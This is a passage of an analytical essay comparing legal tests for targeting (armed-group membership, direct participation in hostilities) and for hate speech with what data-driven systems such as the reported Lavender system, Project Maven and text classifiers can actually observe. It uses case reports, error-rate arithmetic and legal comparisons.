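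| Political official | Civilian, unless he plans or commands operations | Open to attack if he belongs to the armed group, has operational command or plans operations |

Kenneth Watkin, a former head of the Canadian military's legal branch, objected in 2010 that the ICRC's test gives an armed group's support staff a protection that a state's uniformed cooks and drivers lack. Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, also contrasts the ICRC's exclusion of most support roles with the broader American approach. Defenders of the ICRC's test can reply that a civilian contractor who cooks for a state's army isn't a combatant either. The two sides therefore disagree about whether the group's cook is more like the soldier or the contractor. The American argument that a commander could hand the cook a rifle tomorrow is plausible if he has had military training, but weak if he is a sixty-year-old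 who owns a nearby café.

Critics have also said that the ICRC's test allows too much killing. Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2010 that it made people targetable all the time, even though the treaties allow attacks only "for such time" as they take part in hostilities. Huston (2018), in *Attacking Armed Groups*, argues instead that the law does and should treat members of armed groups differently from civilians who join in the fighting. At a meeting recorded by the ICRC (2008), the ICRC's own experts were divided over whether combat function should be the only criterion of membership or one among several.

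The weakness of the American test is the evidence behind its signs of membership. For several of them, including safe houses and clandestine routes, the manual cites court rulings about detainees at Guantánamo Bay. One appeals court called a stay at an al-Qaeda guesthouse "overwhelming" evidence of membership. But those detainees had lawyers and could offer another explanation, and a court could release anyone held by mistake.

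The same problem arises when a fighter has left the group. The Department of Defense puts the onus on him to show clearly that he has left, for example by filing paperwork or joining a reconciliation programme. Someone who slips away, perhaps because his former comrades kill deserters, may leave no such evidence. Under the ICRC's test, his conduct can show that he has left, but an analyst still has to notice that he has stopped doing something.

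For police officers, the difficulty is often deciding whether the force is civilian or part of the armed forces. After the Gaza war of 2008–09, Israel's government argued that the Hamas-run police were part of Hamas's armed forces. A UN fact-finding mission found that the police were a civilian force, although individual officers might also belong to armed groups. The two tests are most alike when applied to political officials. On the American view, the US president would be a lawful target in wartime because he commands the armed forces, but a monarch with a ceremonial role would not.

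### Fighters who can no longer fight

Even a correct finding of combatant status or membership does not always permit an attack. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on a person who is *hors de combat*, French for "out of the fight". This covers anyone who has been captured, clearly shows an intention to surrender, or cannot defend himself because of wounds or sickness. The protection ends if he commits a hostile act or tries to escape. Similar rules apply in wars with armed groups.

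The soldier is still a combatant when he raises his hands to surrender, so his captors must treat him as a prisoner of war and may hold him until active hostilities end. But he no longer poses the threat that justified attacking him. A sleeping soldier may be attacked because he can wake up and fight, but a soldier unconscious from blood loss may not be attacked.

A membership label cannot show this change. If a fighter on a target list is badly wounded on Monday, his name, history and score may be unchanged on Tuesday, when an attack on him would be unlawful. Somebody has to check his condition at the time of the attack. Campaigners also give this as a reason for banning weapons triggered by the presence of people.

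### What officers reported about Lavender

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew sister site Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war. They said that before the war the army had used the term "human target" for senior commanders it could kill at home, and that an officer assembled the evidence on each one by hand. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the army extended the term to every member of Hamas's military wing, regardless of rank. It now needed tens of thousands of names, including those of junior members whom analysts had not routinely tracked, and the officers said it got them from a system called Lavender.

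Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost every one of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It learned from data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for the same features in everyone else. Abraham takes examples of these features from a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The book describes a similar "target machine" but does not name Lavender. The examples include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often.

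People chose the score above which someone became a potential target, and they changed it. B., a senior officer, said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". At its peak the system marked 37,000 people, but B. said the number depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". When the army set the threshold low, the list included many police officers and civil defence workers. Under both legal tests, whether someone is a member of an armed group does not depend on how many targets the air force has.

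About two weeks into the war, the army approved general use of Lavender's lists. From then on, the officers said, they only had to check that the target was a man before bombing the home of a suspected junior militant, since the military wings had no women. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target, sometimes just listening for a male voice. The check could catch some cases of mistaken identity, but a male cook, police officer or former fighter would always pass it.

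B. nevertheless defended the system, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Comparing the system with soldiers is reasonable, but he gave no error rate for the soldiers.

### What a 10 per cent error rate can mean

The army approved the use of Lavender after a manual check of several hundred randomly chosen targets found it 90 per cent accurate. That figure is the system's precision, meaning that 90 of every 100 people it marked were militants. If the rate held for all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 were marked wrongly. They would be less than 0.2 per cent of the people in Gaza who were not militants, so the false positive rate would still be very low. The 90 per cent figure does not show how many militants the system missed.

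The error rate also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. Abraham writes in one passage that the sample measured "affiliation with Hamas", and in another that the 10 per cent were people outside its military wing. These standards are very different, because Hamas also ran Gaza's ministries and police. If, in a sample of 100, 25 of the 90 people counted as correct were cooks, clerks and police officers with no combat role, the error rate on the ICRC's test would be 35 per cent instead of 10.

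The check also applied only to one list at one time. In an invented example, 20,000 people score above the original cut-off and 90 per cent of them are militants. A lower cut-off then adds 17,000 people, of whom 60 per cent are militants. Precision for the whole list falls to 76 per cent, and wrong labels rise from 2,000 to 8,800. The added group has a smaller share of militants because people with lower scores should be less likely to be militants, if the scores are at all informative.

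Some mistakes happen after the labelling. B. said that most of Lavender's errors arose when a target gave his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, and the army then bombed the person who had it. A sample that checked only whether the named man belonged to Hamas would miss these errors. The rate also excludes the relatives and neighbours who died when the label was right.

One officer said that mistakes were "treated statistically". The law presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, but an average of 90 per cent cannot show which people on the list are the doubtful cases.

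### The military's account, and reports up to November 2026

The Israeli military rejects this account. In its statement to the *Guardian*, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. In an explanation published in June 2024 and updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) added that being in the database cannot be the sole basis for identifying someone as a target. It said that an analyst must examine the intelligence, an authorised officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike.

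The IDF's denial that it uses prediction is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 lecture in which Unit 8200's head of data science described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that this tool was either Lavender or another built on the same technology. If it was another tool, the IDF's description of Lavender could still be accurate. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

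Much of the rest of the two accounts may be compatible, because the IDF mostly describes what its directives require, while the officers described what their units did in the first weeks of the war, and armies do break their own directives. Outsiders have few ways to check. The officers spoke to +972 anonymously, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that nobody can fully test the reported claims without access to the military's systems.

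In September 2026 Yuval Abraham, who wrote the 2024 investigation, and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. According to CNA's *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza* (2026), the film uses conversations with 24 anonymous Israeli military or intelligence whistleblowers. That is four times as many as in the first report, but their testimony is not wholly independent evidence. A *Guardian* editorial, reprinted as Internazionale's *Perché Naza spaventa Israele* (2026), notes that the film builds on revelations already published by +972, Local Call and the *Guardian*.

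*Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that the military published a seven-point rebuttal on 1 October, repeating that Lavender is not a list of approved targets. The military also objected that the interviewees mostly knew only the early intelligence stages, not how commanders plan and approve strikes. This weakens their testimony about final approval, but not their testimony about marking people as militants, which is part of those early stages.

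Critics have since shifted their attention from how the system worked to its consequences. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that found that Lavender violated humanitarian law. Ben Daniel's objection in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (+972, 2026) would apply even if every label were correct. He argues that under the laws of war, attacks are examined one at a time, which reveals almost nothing about the overall result once an army produces targets by the thousand.

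### How contact data can match membership without showing function

The 2023 lecture and the Unit 8200 commander's book describe the general method, so we can examine how membership differs from function without deciding whose account of Lavender is right.

1. Analysts compile a list of known members. An entry may record that a man belongs to Hamas without recording what he does there. A source who worked with Lavender's data scientists told Abraham that they used "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data.
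2. Engineers collect what surveillance has recorded about everyone on the list, such as calls, chat groups, phones and movements.
3. The program finds patterns that are common on the list and rarer in the general population. A rifleman and a cook in the same battalion may phone the same commander and visit the same building every day, so the pattern fits both.
4. The program scores everyone else by resemblance to the people on the list. Human Rights Watch identifies the technique in the lecture as positive-unlabelled learning, which uses confirmed examples of militants but no confirmed examples of civilians. The program may therefore never learn how a militant's brother or a paramedic differs from a militant.
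5. Officers choose a cut-off, and everyone above it becomes a suspected militant. The score does not show whether a man fires rockets or cooks rice for those who do.

More surveillance of the same kind would help less than it seems. It could confirm that the cook phones the commander every morning, but the call log would look the same whether they discussed an ambush or the day's meals.

War can also change what a feature indicates. Moving house often might be suspicious in peacetime, but on 13 October 2023 Israel ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza. Phones also changed hands as families separated and networks failed. Human Rights Watch considers a phone an unreliable proxy for a person in those conditions. Lavender's engineers may have corrected for these changes, but they have published no evidence that they did.

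Data can sometimes reveal a person's function. If a phone is at the launch site every time a rocket is fired, its owner probably has more than a support role. Intercepted orders can be even better evidence. In the 2023 lecture, the Unit 8200 officer said that the system had identified commanders of Hamas missile squads during the fighting of May 2021. Missile squad commander is a combat role under either legal test, so a system trained to find people in that role would predict something much closer to the legal criterion, and produce a far shorter list, than one trained to find any member of Hamas.

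## Direct participation in hostilities: from conduct to observed pattern

A shopkeeper who belongs to no army or armed group can still lose his protection from attack if he picks up a rifle or plants a mine. Civilians are protected "unless and for such time as" they take a direct part in hostilities, a rule that also applies in wars between states under Article 51(3) of Additional Protocol I. The rule depends on what a person is doing, while the tests of membership depend on his place in an organisation. No treaty defines "a direct part in hostilities". The US Department of Defense uses the phrase in its manual but adds that this does not mean the United States has adopted the rule in Article 51.

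### The three Red Cross tests

In the ICRC's 2009 guidance, Melzer set out three tests, and an act must pass all of them to count as direct participation.

The first is a threshold of harm. The act must be likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects. The harm need not happen. Tapping the phones of the enemy's high command and clearing mines the enemy has laid both meet this threshold, but refusing to act as an informer does not.

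Direct causation requires that the act cause the harm in one causal step or be an integral part of a specific operation that does. Someone who plants a roadside bomb meets this test, but someone who assembles it in a workshop does not. The experts whom the ICRC consulted disagreed about the bomb-maker. A lookout at an ambush takes a direct part even if the ambush would have succeeded without him, while factory workers who make the rifles do not, although nobody could fight without rifles. Melzer rejected wider standards such as "materially facilitating harm" because they would cover the entire war effort and leave much of the population open to attack.

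The last test, belligerent nexus, requires that the act be designed to help one side by harming the other. Villagers who block a road so that insurgents can withdraw meet this test. Refugees who fill the road as they flee do not, even if they delay an army as effectively as a barricade, because their flight is not designed to help either side. A man who shoots at marauding soldiers to stop them looting and killing also fails the test. Melzer meant the objective purpose of the act, which an observer can work out from the circumstances, rather than each participant's private motives.

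### The American and Israeli approaches

The US military weighs the circumstances of an act together instead of requiring it to pass separate tests, an approach that Krebsbach contrasts with the ICRC's. *Crowdsourced War* (Hathaway, Pe'er and Vera, 2025) reports that under the 2023 edition of the US manual, direct participation includes acts that "effectively and substantially contribute" to an enemy's ability to fight. These can include training, logistical support, and giving a fighter food or a safe house. The manual excludes workers in a munitions factory far from the fighting.

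Israel's Supreme Court considered the question in December 2006, after campaigners challenged the army's policy of killing suspected militants. The government argued that such people were "unlawful combatants" whom it could attack at any time. The International Commission of Jurists reports that the court rejected this argument and held that they remain civilians, open to attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. *Public Committee Against Torture v. Government* (Barak, Rivlin and Beinisch, 2006) concluded that customary law does not always forbid these killings or always permit them. Under the ruling, the army has to examine each case before an attack, and there has to be an independent investigation afterwards.

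On causation, the Israeli court was more permissive than the ICRC. It held that someone who services the weapons that fighters use takes a direct part in hostilities, however far he is from the battlefield, but that someone who only gives money does not. The court also required an investigation after an attack, which is a real safeguard. The investigation would also give engineers a record they usually lack, showing whether the people killed had in fact been taking part.

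### How long a civilian stays targetable

The meaning of "for such time" is as disputed as the meaning of "direct". Hathaway and colleagues give the example of a civilian who plants a roadside bomb. On the ICRC's narrow reading, an enemy may attack him from when he sets out until he has returned from the operation. On the broad reading, the period begins when he plans the attack or buys the parts and may continue for some time after he gets home, so he could be a lawful target for several weeks rather than a few hours.

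A farmer who occasionally acts as a lookout for an armed group is a harder case. Under the ICRC's guidance, he regains his protection from attack every time he returns to his fields. Critics call this the revolving door. Kenneth Watkin compared it to a carnival shooting gallery, in which soldiers must wait for an opponent to pop out from behind a door. The American manual denies protection between hostile acts to anyone who engages in a pattern of them. The Israeli court took a middle position, restoring protection to someone who takes part sporadically and then withdraws, but not to someone who only rests briefly between attacks.

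Melzer called the revolving door "an integral part, not a malfunction" of the law. A civilian who has gone home poses no military threat at that moment, and even repeated participation does not reliably predict what he will do next. Melzer also thought that armies could not reliably establish who had fought repeatedly and meant to do so again. An army whose drones follow a man for weeks may now have a fair record of what he did, though not of what he intends, which weakens this last argument a little.

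The shooting gallery comparison also exaggerates the problem. The continuous combat function test already covers an armed group's regular fighters, so the dispute is about people who fight repeatedly without belonging to such a group.

The broad American approach is the best suited to databases, because software can count a man's recorded acts and keep him on a list. Applying the narrow reading requires knowing what he is doing at the time. Getting off the list may be difficult, because under the broad approach he must clearly show that he has stopped participating. Hathaway and colleagues point out that a village lookout may be unable to do so if the group would kill him for renouncing it.

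### Six civilians and what a sensor can see

| Person | Red Cross guidance | Broader readings |
|---|---|---|
| Driver taking ammunition to a firing position at the front | Almost certainly taking a direct part | Taking a direct part |
| Driver taking ammunition from a factory to a port | Protected, though the truck is a lawful target | May count, as logistical support |
| Civilian who reports a missile with a phone app | Taking a direct part while sending the report | May be targetable between reports if she sends them repeatedly |
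| Farmer who fights at night | Targetable from setting out until he has put his weapon away and returned to other activities | Targetable by day too, once there is a pattern |
| Villager whom fighters force to act as a lookout | Taking a direct part despite the threats | The same, and perhaps between occasions |
| Engineer at a company that makes targeting software | Protected while designing the product, but not while helping to pick targets for a particular strike | May count for design work alone |

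In October 2022, several people in southern Ukraine saw a Russian cruise missile overhead, pointed their phones at it and pressed a button in an app called ePPO. The app calculated the missile's path from each phone's location and compass, and air defence stations had the result within seven seconds. Ukrainian forces then shot the missile down. On the narrow reading, the users were lawful targets only for about as long as it took to send the report. On the broad reading, someone who uses the app every week might also be a lawful target between reports, even while asleep at home.

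In the engineer's case, Hathaway and colleagues cite a Pentagon lawyer's opinion, which the American manual quotes, that civilians in the wartime atomic bomb programme were important enough to be lawful targets. An enemy of the United States could apply the same reasoning to the civilians who write American targeting software.

Drone video is most useful when a driver is delivering shells to a battery that is firing, because the drone can follow his truck there and record the gunners unloading it. But another man may bring the gunners dinner along the same road at the same hour. Melzer treats this man's help as indirect however close he comes to the battery, because nearness in time or place is only a clue to causation. The two deliveries may look identical on video if the crates stay closed.

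Sometimes only the orders establish the causal link. A crew loading bombs takes a direct part in hostilities if the bombs are going onto an aircraft for tomorrow's raid, but not if they are being shipped to another depot. An intercepted message could distinguish the two cases, but more footage of the loading would not.

Belligerent nexus often depends on events outside the picture. To tell refugees on a road from villagers blocking it for the insurgents, an observer has to know who is retreating and which way the army is coming. A commander with a map and radio reports might know this, but a model that receives only video lacks this information. Video also cannot show that a lookout was coerced, but this does not affect his legal status, because under Melzer's guidance threats do not restore his protection. The limits of video matter more for a driver who does not know that someone has hidden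 a bomb in his van. Melzer regards him as protected, but from above he looks exactly like a driver who knows about the bomb.

Phone records can reveal more than imagery, but they are also incomplete. Hathaway and colleagues cite the execution of Hennadiy Merchynskyi in the Ukrainian village of Motyzhyn, after Russian troops found pictures of their tanks on his phone. The pictures alone could not show whether he had sent them to anyone, and summary execution is a crime even if he had.

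An act has to pass all three tests, so doubts about each of them add up. Suppose an analyst is 90 per cent sure that an act passes each test, meaning that it would cause enough harm, the link is direct and the nexus exists. If the three doubts are independent, she should be only about 73 per cent sure that the person is taking a direct part.

### Strikes based on patterns of behaviour

Armies sometimes attack people they cannot name because those people's behaviour matches that of fighters. Commentators call these attacks signature strikes. Some signatures are hostile acts in themselves. If four men start firing a mortar, an army does not need to know who they are to attack them. Other signatures, such as night journeys and meetings in remote places, suggest only that people associate with fighters.

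The Department of Defense counts the frequency, intensity and duration of someone's participation among its signs of membership. Melzer also accepts that repeated participation can reveal a continuous combat function. A record of conduct can therefore lead to a finding of membership, and the army then need not wait for another hostile act before attacking. The finding depends on each earlier act having been classified correctly. If an analyst repeatedly mistakes dinner deliveries for ammunition runs, the errors will look like a convincing pattern of participation.

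Errors of this kind are hard to discover after a strike. The Intercept (2019) reported that the US military had classed people killed in Somalia as non-civilians because of "circumstantial factors" or an association with the armed group al-Shabaab. The military did not explain the factors or say what counted as an association. It classed one of the dead as a terrorist although he apparently had no such association. If officials judge the dead by the same signs that led to the attack, their casualty figures will tend to confirm that the attack was lawful.

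### An attempt to program the law

To answer critics who think that such rules can't be programmed, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers (2022) outlined a hypothetical weapon system that would apply all the main legal tests itself, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*. Their design follows a commander's usual sequence of setting goals, analysing targets, choosing a weapon, attacking and assessing the result. The system would use learned models to cope with a changing battlefield and explicit rules so that people could inspect its reasoning.

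The rules use two quantities, the military advantage expected from an attack (MA) and the incidental harm expected to civilians (IH). An attack is proportionate, and so legal in that respect, if IH/MA is no greater than a fixed limit, p. To minimise harm, the system selects the option with the lowest ratio. When several targets offer a similar advantage, another rule selects the one whose attack would endanger civilians least. The printed formula for this rule has an easily corrected error. It also selects the second of two targets whenever their advantages are *not* similar, although the law does not require that choice.

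The ratio is a bigger problem. Suppose one way of attacking would probably kill two civilians for an advantage of 10, and another would probably kill one for an advantage of 4. The ratios are 0.2 and 0.25. If p is 0.3, both attacks are legal, and the rule for minimising harm selects the one that kills more civilians. A commander may consider lost advantage when deciding which precautions are feasible, but the law does not require her to divide civilian deaths by military advantage, which has no unit of measurement.

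Kwik and colleagues acknowledge that both quantities are hard to measure, and they do not claim anyone could build the system in practice. They treat distinction as a matter of gathering intelligence to verify that a target is valid. Their formulas therefore apply to targets that a person or system has already classified, and the difficulties with causation and nexus arise before any calculation.

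### The vehicle at Barisha

Project Maven is the Pentagon's main programme for using AI in targeting. Its computer vision models are used to detect people, vehicles and other objects in footage from drones and satellites, and its software combines the results with other intelligence. Google worked on the project until 2018, when the company withdrew after protests and the data company Palantir took over.

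Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes a strike near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019. US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, and most American surveillance was trained on it. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters hit a vehicle carrying three men about 300 metres from the raid. Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo died, and the third man, Barakat, lost his right arm. He told NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press and had stopped for coffee.

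The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after NPR investigated the strike, but never released the results. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake came when someone took the vehicle's approach for an attempt to join the fight. Fighters driving to reinforce al-Baghdadi would have been taking a direct part in hostilities, and a commander in the middle of a raid had some reason to fear that. But labourers driving home along the same road would have produced the same detection, so a more accurate detector would not have saved them. The human observers missed the vehicle, and if Maven had missed it too, the men might have got home.

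### The case that AI improves distinction

Many governments expect AI to make attacks more precise and reduce needless casualties. A model that detects a vehicle people missed could also detect a child in a courtyard, and the commander could then call off the strike. Continuous tracking could show that the farmer has hidden his rifle and gone back to his fields, which would make the ICRC's narrow reading easier to apply than it was in 2009. Sensors can also be useful without solving every problem of distinction. Kwik and colleagues note that a weapon that is poor at telling military objects from civilian ones may still be lawful if it is designed for use underwater, where it is unlikely to encounter civilians.

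These are good arguments for using AI to look for civilians, but they are less persuasive for systems meant to find more targets faster, which is one of Maven's aims. A system that halved civilian deaths per strike but tripled the number of strikes would raise total civilian deaths by half.

There is also little public evidence on how well the early models worked. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of Shabibi's investigation, relays Manson's finding that the first models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes below 10 per cent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, since the models learned from thousands of hours of Somali drone footage. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians.

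### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven arrived in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged US strikes there in the two years before its arrival with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the main results.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

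Most of the increase in deaths corresponds to the increase in strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60, which accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. Maven may still have contributed to these deaths, because a system meant to find more targets may have led to more strikes. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is weaker evidence, because with so few strikes in the earlier period, a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

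Any of three other changes at about the same time could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. The White House would neither confirm nor deny this. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more.

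The source of the records also changed. Airwars notes in *US Forces in Somalia* that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of Airwars's information on strikes before 2019. This change falls in the middle of the later period, so some of the apparent increase could come from differences in how strikes were recorded.

Shabibi (2026) does not go as far as blaming the software for the rise in civilian deaths, though the title of the version in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, might lead readers to blame it. He accepts that other factors contributed, and says that the Pentagon's secrecy about which strikes used AI makes AI's role almost impossible to establish. His narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, is sound, though the same secrecy would also hide any benefit.

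A better comparison would use the nine months between March and December 2017, when the looser rules reportedly applied but Maven had not yet arrived. If the rate of civilian harm had already risen during those months, the rules would be a more likely cause than the software. An even better comparison would be possible if the Pentagon disclosed which strikes used Maven, because researchers could then compare them with other strikes from the same months. But US Africa Command stopped sharing its casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026).

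## Hate speech: from incitement to a property of text

The main legal tests for hate speech depend on who is speaking, to whom and at what moment, as well as on the words. A content moderator can therefore have the whole post on her screen and still lack facts she needs to apply those tests. An analyst watching a road through a drone's camera has a similar problem, because he rarely sees the fact that makes a driver a lawful target. A classifier that reads only the words ignores the speaker, audience and timing, and so treats hatefulness as a property of text.

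### Three meanings of the term

In law, hate speech usually means speech that a state may or must forbid, often because it could lead listeners to act against a group. On a platform, it means what the company's hate speech rules prohibit, and users who break them can lose a post or an account. Meta's rules, for example, forbid direct attacks on people because of characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation, whether or not anyone is likely to act on them. In research, hate speech means the posts that annotators marked as hateful under their instructions.

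Research definitions of hate speech can be very broad. *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions* (Korre, Muti and colleagues, 2024) compared definitions from laws, platforms, dictionaries, Wikipedia and research papers. Seventeen of the 30 research papers had borrowed theirs from another paper, a law or a platform's policy. A dataset of tweets in Levantine Arabic, for instance, used an American legal scholar's definition, which covers any communication that disparages people for a characteristic such as religion, gender or sexual orientation. The Syrian provision in the comparison covers only race, and the Jordanian one emphasises physical action. A tweet mocking gay men could therefore count as hate speech in the dataset without breaking either provision.

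The American definition doesn't mention the speaker's position, the audience or any consequence. That suits annotators, who often see a post on its own, and it may suit a study of how often people insult minorities. But a platform that buys a classifier trained on such labels is buying software that detects disparagement.

### Incitement in international, German and American law

Article 20(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, requires states to prohibit "advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred" that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. Some states left serious incitement unpunished while using vague laws against the minorities that such laws should protect. UN expert workshops on this problem led to the Rabat Plan of Action in October 2012. The UN published the plan in an addendum to the *Annual report of the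 United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013).

The plan sets a high threshold for criminal punishment, based on six factors: context, speaker, intent, content and form, extent, and likelihood of harm. According to the *One-pager on "incitement to hatred"* (2022), a statement is a crime only if it meets the threshold on all six. "Hatred" here means intense and irrational enmity towards a group, and "advocacy" requires an intention to promote it publicly, so recklessness is not enough. Less serious speech may justify a civil penalty or no penalty.

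Section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code is one European provision of this type. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (von Cossel, 2026) breaks its first variant into elements. The speaker must incite hatred or call for violent or arbitrary measures. The target must be a national, racial, religious or ethnic group, a section of the population, or a person who belongs to one. The speech must be "suited to causing a disturbance of the public peace", but a prosecutor doesn't have to show that anyone was about to act. The penalty is three months to five years in prison.

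One post in von Cossel's data called ethnic Germans "potatoes" and subhuman, and said they should be wiped out. He considers it lawful under this provision. The post calls for violence against a protected group, but as the majority in Germany, ethnic Germans do not face a realistic threat of exclusion, so in his view the post is not suited to disturbing the peace. If he is right, the post's legality depends on a fact about German society that is not in the post.

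The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992 with a reservation that Article 20 would not restrict speech its constitution protects. In the leading US case, *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Clarence Brandenburg, who had said at a filmed Ku Klux Klan rally that "revengeance" might be necessary if the government went on suppressing white people. The Court held that a state may punish advocacy of violence or lawbreaking only if the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Hatred is not part of the test. A post urging people to burn down mosques "one day" might be a crime in Germany, but it would probably be protected in the United States because it does not call for imminent violence.

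Police sometimes have to judge whether speech is legal before a court can. At protests in the Berlin district of Kreuzberg in 2025, officers carried lists of criminal and lawful slogans, according to Publix, a journalism centre in the city. The lists classed "Jews murder children" as illegal and "Israel murders children" as legal. Such a list is a simple classifier. It follows a legal distinction between attacking a people and attacking a state, but a speaker who says "Israel" and means Jews will not be flagged.

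### What a post can show

The Council of Europe's *Toolkit for analysing a case of hate speech*, which represents its author's own views, breaks the Rabat factors into smaller questions for human evaluators, who need information from outside the post to answer many of them.

| Factor | What the post shows | What account or audience data could add | What needs knowledge of events |
|---|---|---|---|
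| Content and form | How direct and aggressive the wording is | Whether followers understand a code or a joke | Whether it repeats a hateful story already in circulation |
| Speaker | Sometimes a name or title | Following, and credibility with the audience | Public office, and power over the group |
| Intent | A stated aim, if there is one | Earlier posts, choice of audience, a later apology | Past actions for or against the group |
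| Extent | Very little | Views, shares, repetition, public or closed setting | Whether other media spread it |
| Context | Very little | Very little | Recent violence, common stereotypes, political representation |
| Likelihood of harm | Whether it proposes an action | Whether the audience is hostile and able to act | Whether violence is already close |

Since a statement must meet all six conditions, a classifier that reads only the text can sometimes rule the offence out but can never establish it. If a post contains no hostility even to readers who know the speaker's codes, nobody needs to check how widely it was viewed. This is a reasonable argument for using text classifiers to screen posts before human review.

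A platform could also consider more than the text. It knows an account's followers and history better than most courts do, and a language model with access to the news could look up recent attacks on a mosque. Timing is harder to fix, because when a platform checks a post on upload, nobody has seen it yet and the speaker has had no chance to apologise or repeat it. Both extent and evidence of intent may be different a day later.

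People find the factors hard to measure too. The toolkit offers scales, such as "some", "moderate" or "high" for the extent of negative stereotypes in a society, and states that some answers depend on the evaluator's experience. Two evaluators could easily choose different points on the scale.

### One sentence in five settings

Suppose a stranger posts "We know where you queers live" under a photograph of a couple's front door. The post is probably a threat, and the photograph matters as much as the words. Article 20(2) would not apply, because it covers only national, racial and religious hatred. An American prosecutor would not need to meet the *Brandenburg* test, because US law treats true threats separately from incitement. Under *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), she would have to show that the stranger at least consciously disregarded the risk that the couple would take the words as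 threatening violence.

The local newspaper then quotes the sentence in a headline. The words are the same, but the newspaper is reporting them and does not intend to promote hatred. Quotation marks give a classifier some help, but someone who wants to repeat a threat can also use them.

A comedian uses the sentence as the slogan of a fictional estate agency that has just realised that gay people buy homes. Readers can recognise the satire only if they know the comedian or see the rest of the sketch. The toolkit warns that words meant as harmless sarcasm can still cause harm, because some audiences may take them literally and act on them.

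The organiser of a gay choir sends the same sentence to its members, with a date for singing carols at their homes. "Queer" was an insult that many gay people now use for themselves. A moderator would want to know whether the organiser is gay, but his profile may not show this. The platform could infer his sexuality from his other activity and excuse the word, but it would then have created a sensitive record about him.

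Finally, the couple repost the threat with details of a vigil outside their house. This is counter-speech, a public response to hatred. A language model that processes the whole post should classify it correctly, but a filter that searches for copies of the original threat may delete the couple's post too.

An annotator who sees only the bare sentence has to give all five uses the same label, and would probably choose "hateful". If researchers treat that label as ground truth, a classifier that flags all five has perfect precision. If each use is judged as a separate act, only one of the five flags is clearly right. Meta allows people to quote hateful speech to condemn it or to use a slur about themselves, but expects them to make their intention clear. The choir organiser would likewise have to make clear that he was joking.

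### Three datasets labelled by law

Some researchers have tried to bring the labels closer to legal rules. *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues, 2023) uses eleven definitions: two from Canada's Criminal Code, four from provincial or territorial human rights codes and five from platforms' rules. In *Hate Speech According to the Law* (Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024), three people with training in law or criminology judged tweets under Greek, Italian and UK law. In *A Novel Dataset for Classifying German Hate Speech Comments with Criminal Relevance* (Kums, Meyer and colleagues, 2025), six prosecutors from a German cybercrime office labelled the first batch of comments, and trained students and academic staff labelled the rest.

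Alpha in the table measures agreement beyond chance, as kappa does. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall into a score for each label, then averages those scores so that a rare label counts as much as a common one.

| | Luo and colleagues | Korre and colleagues | Kums and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 488 at first, 2,204 after additions | 100 | 1,190 |
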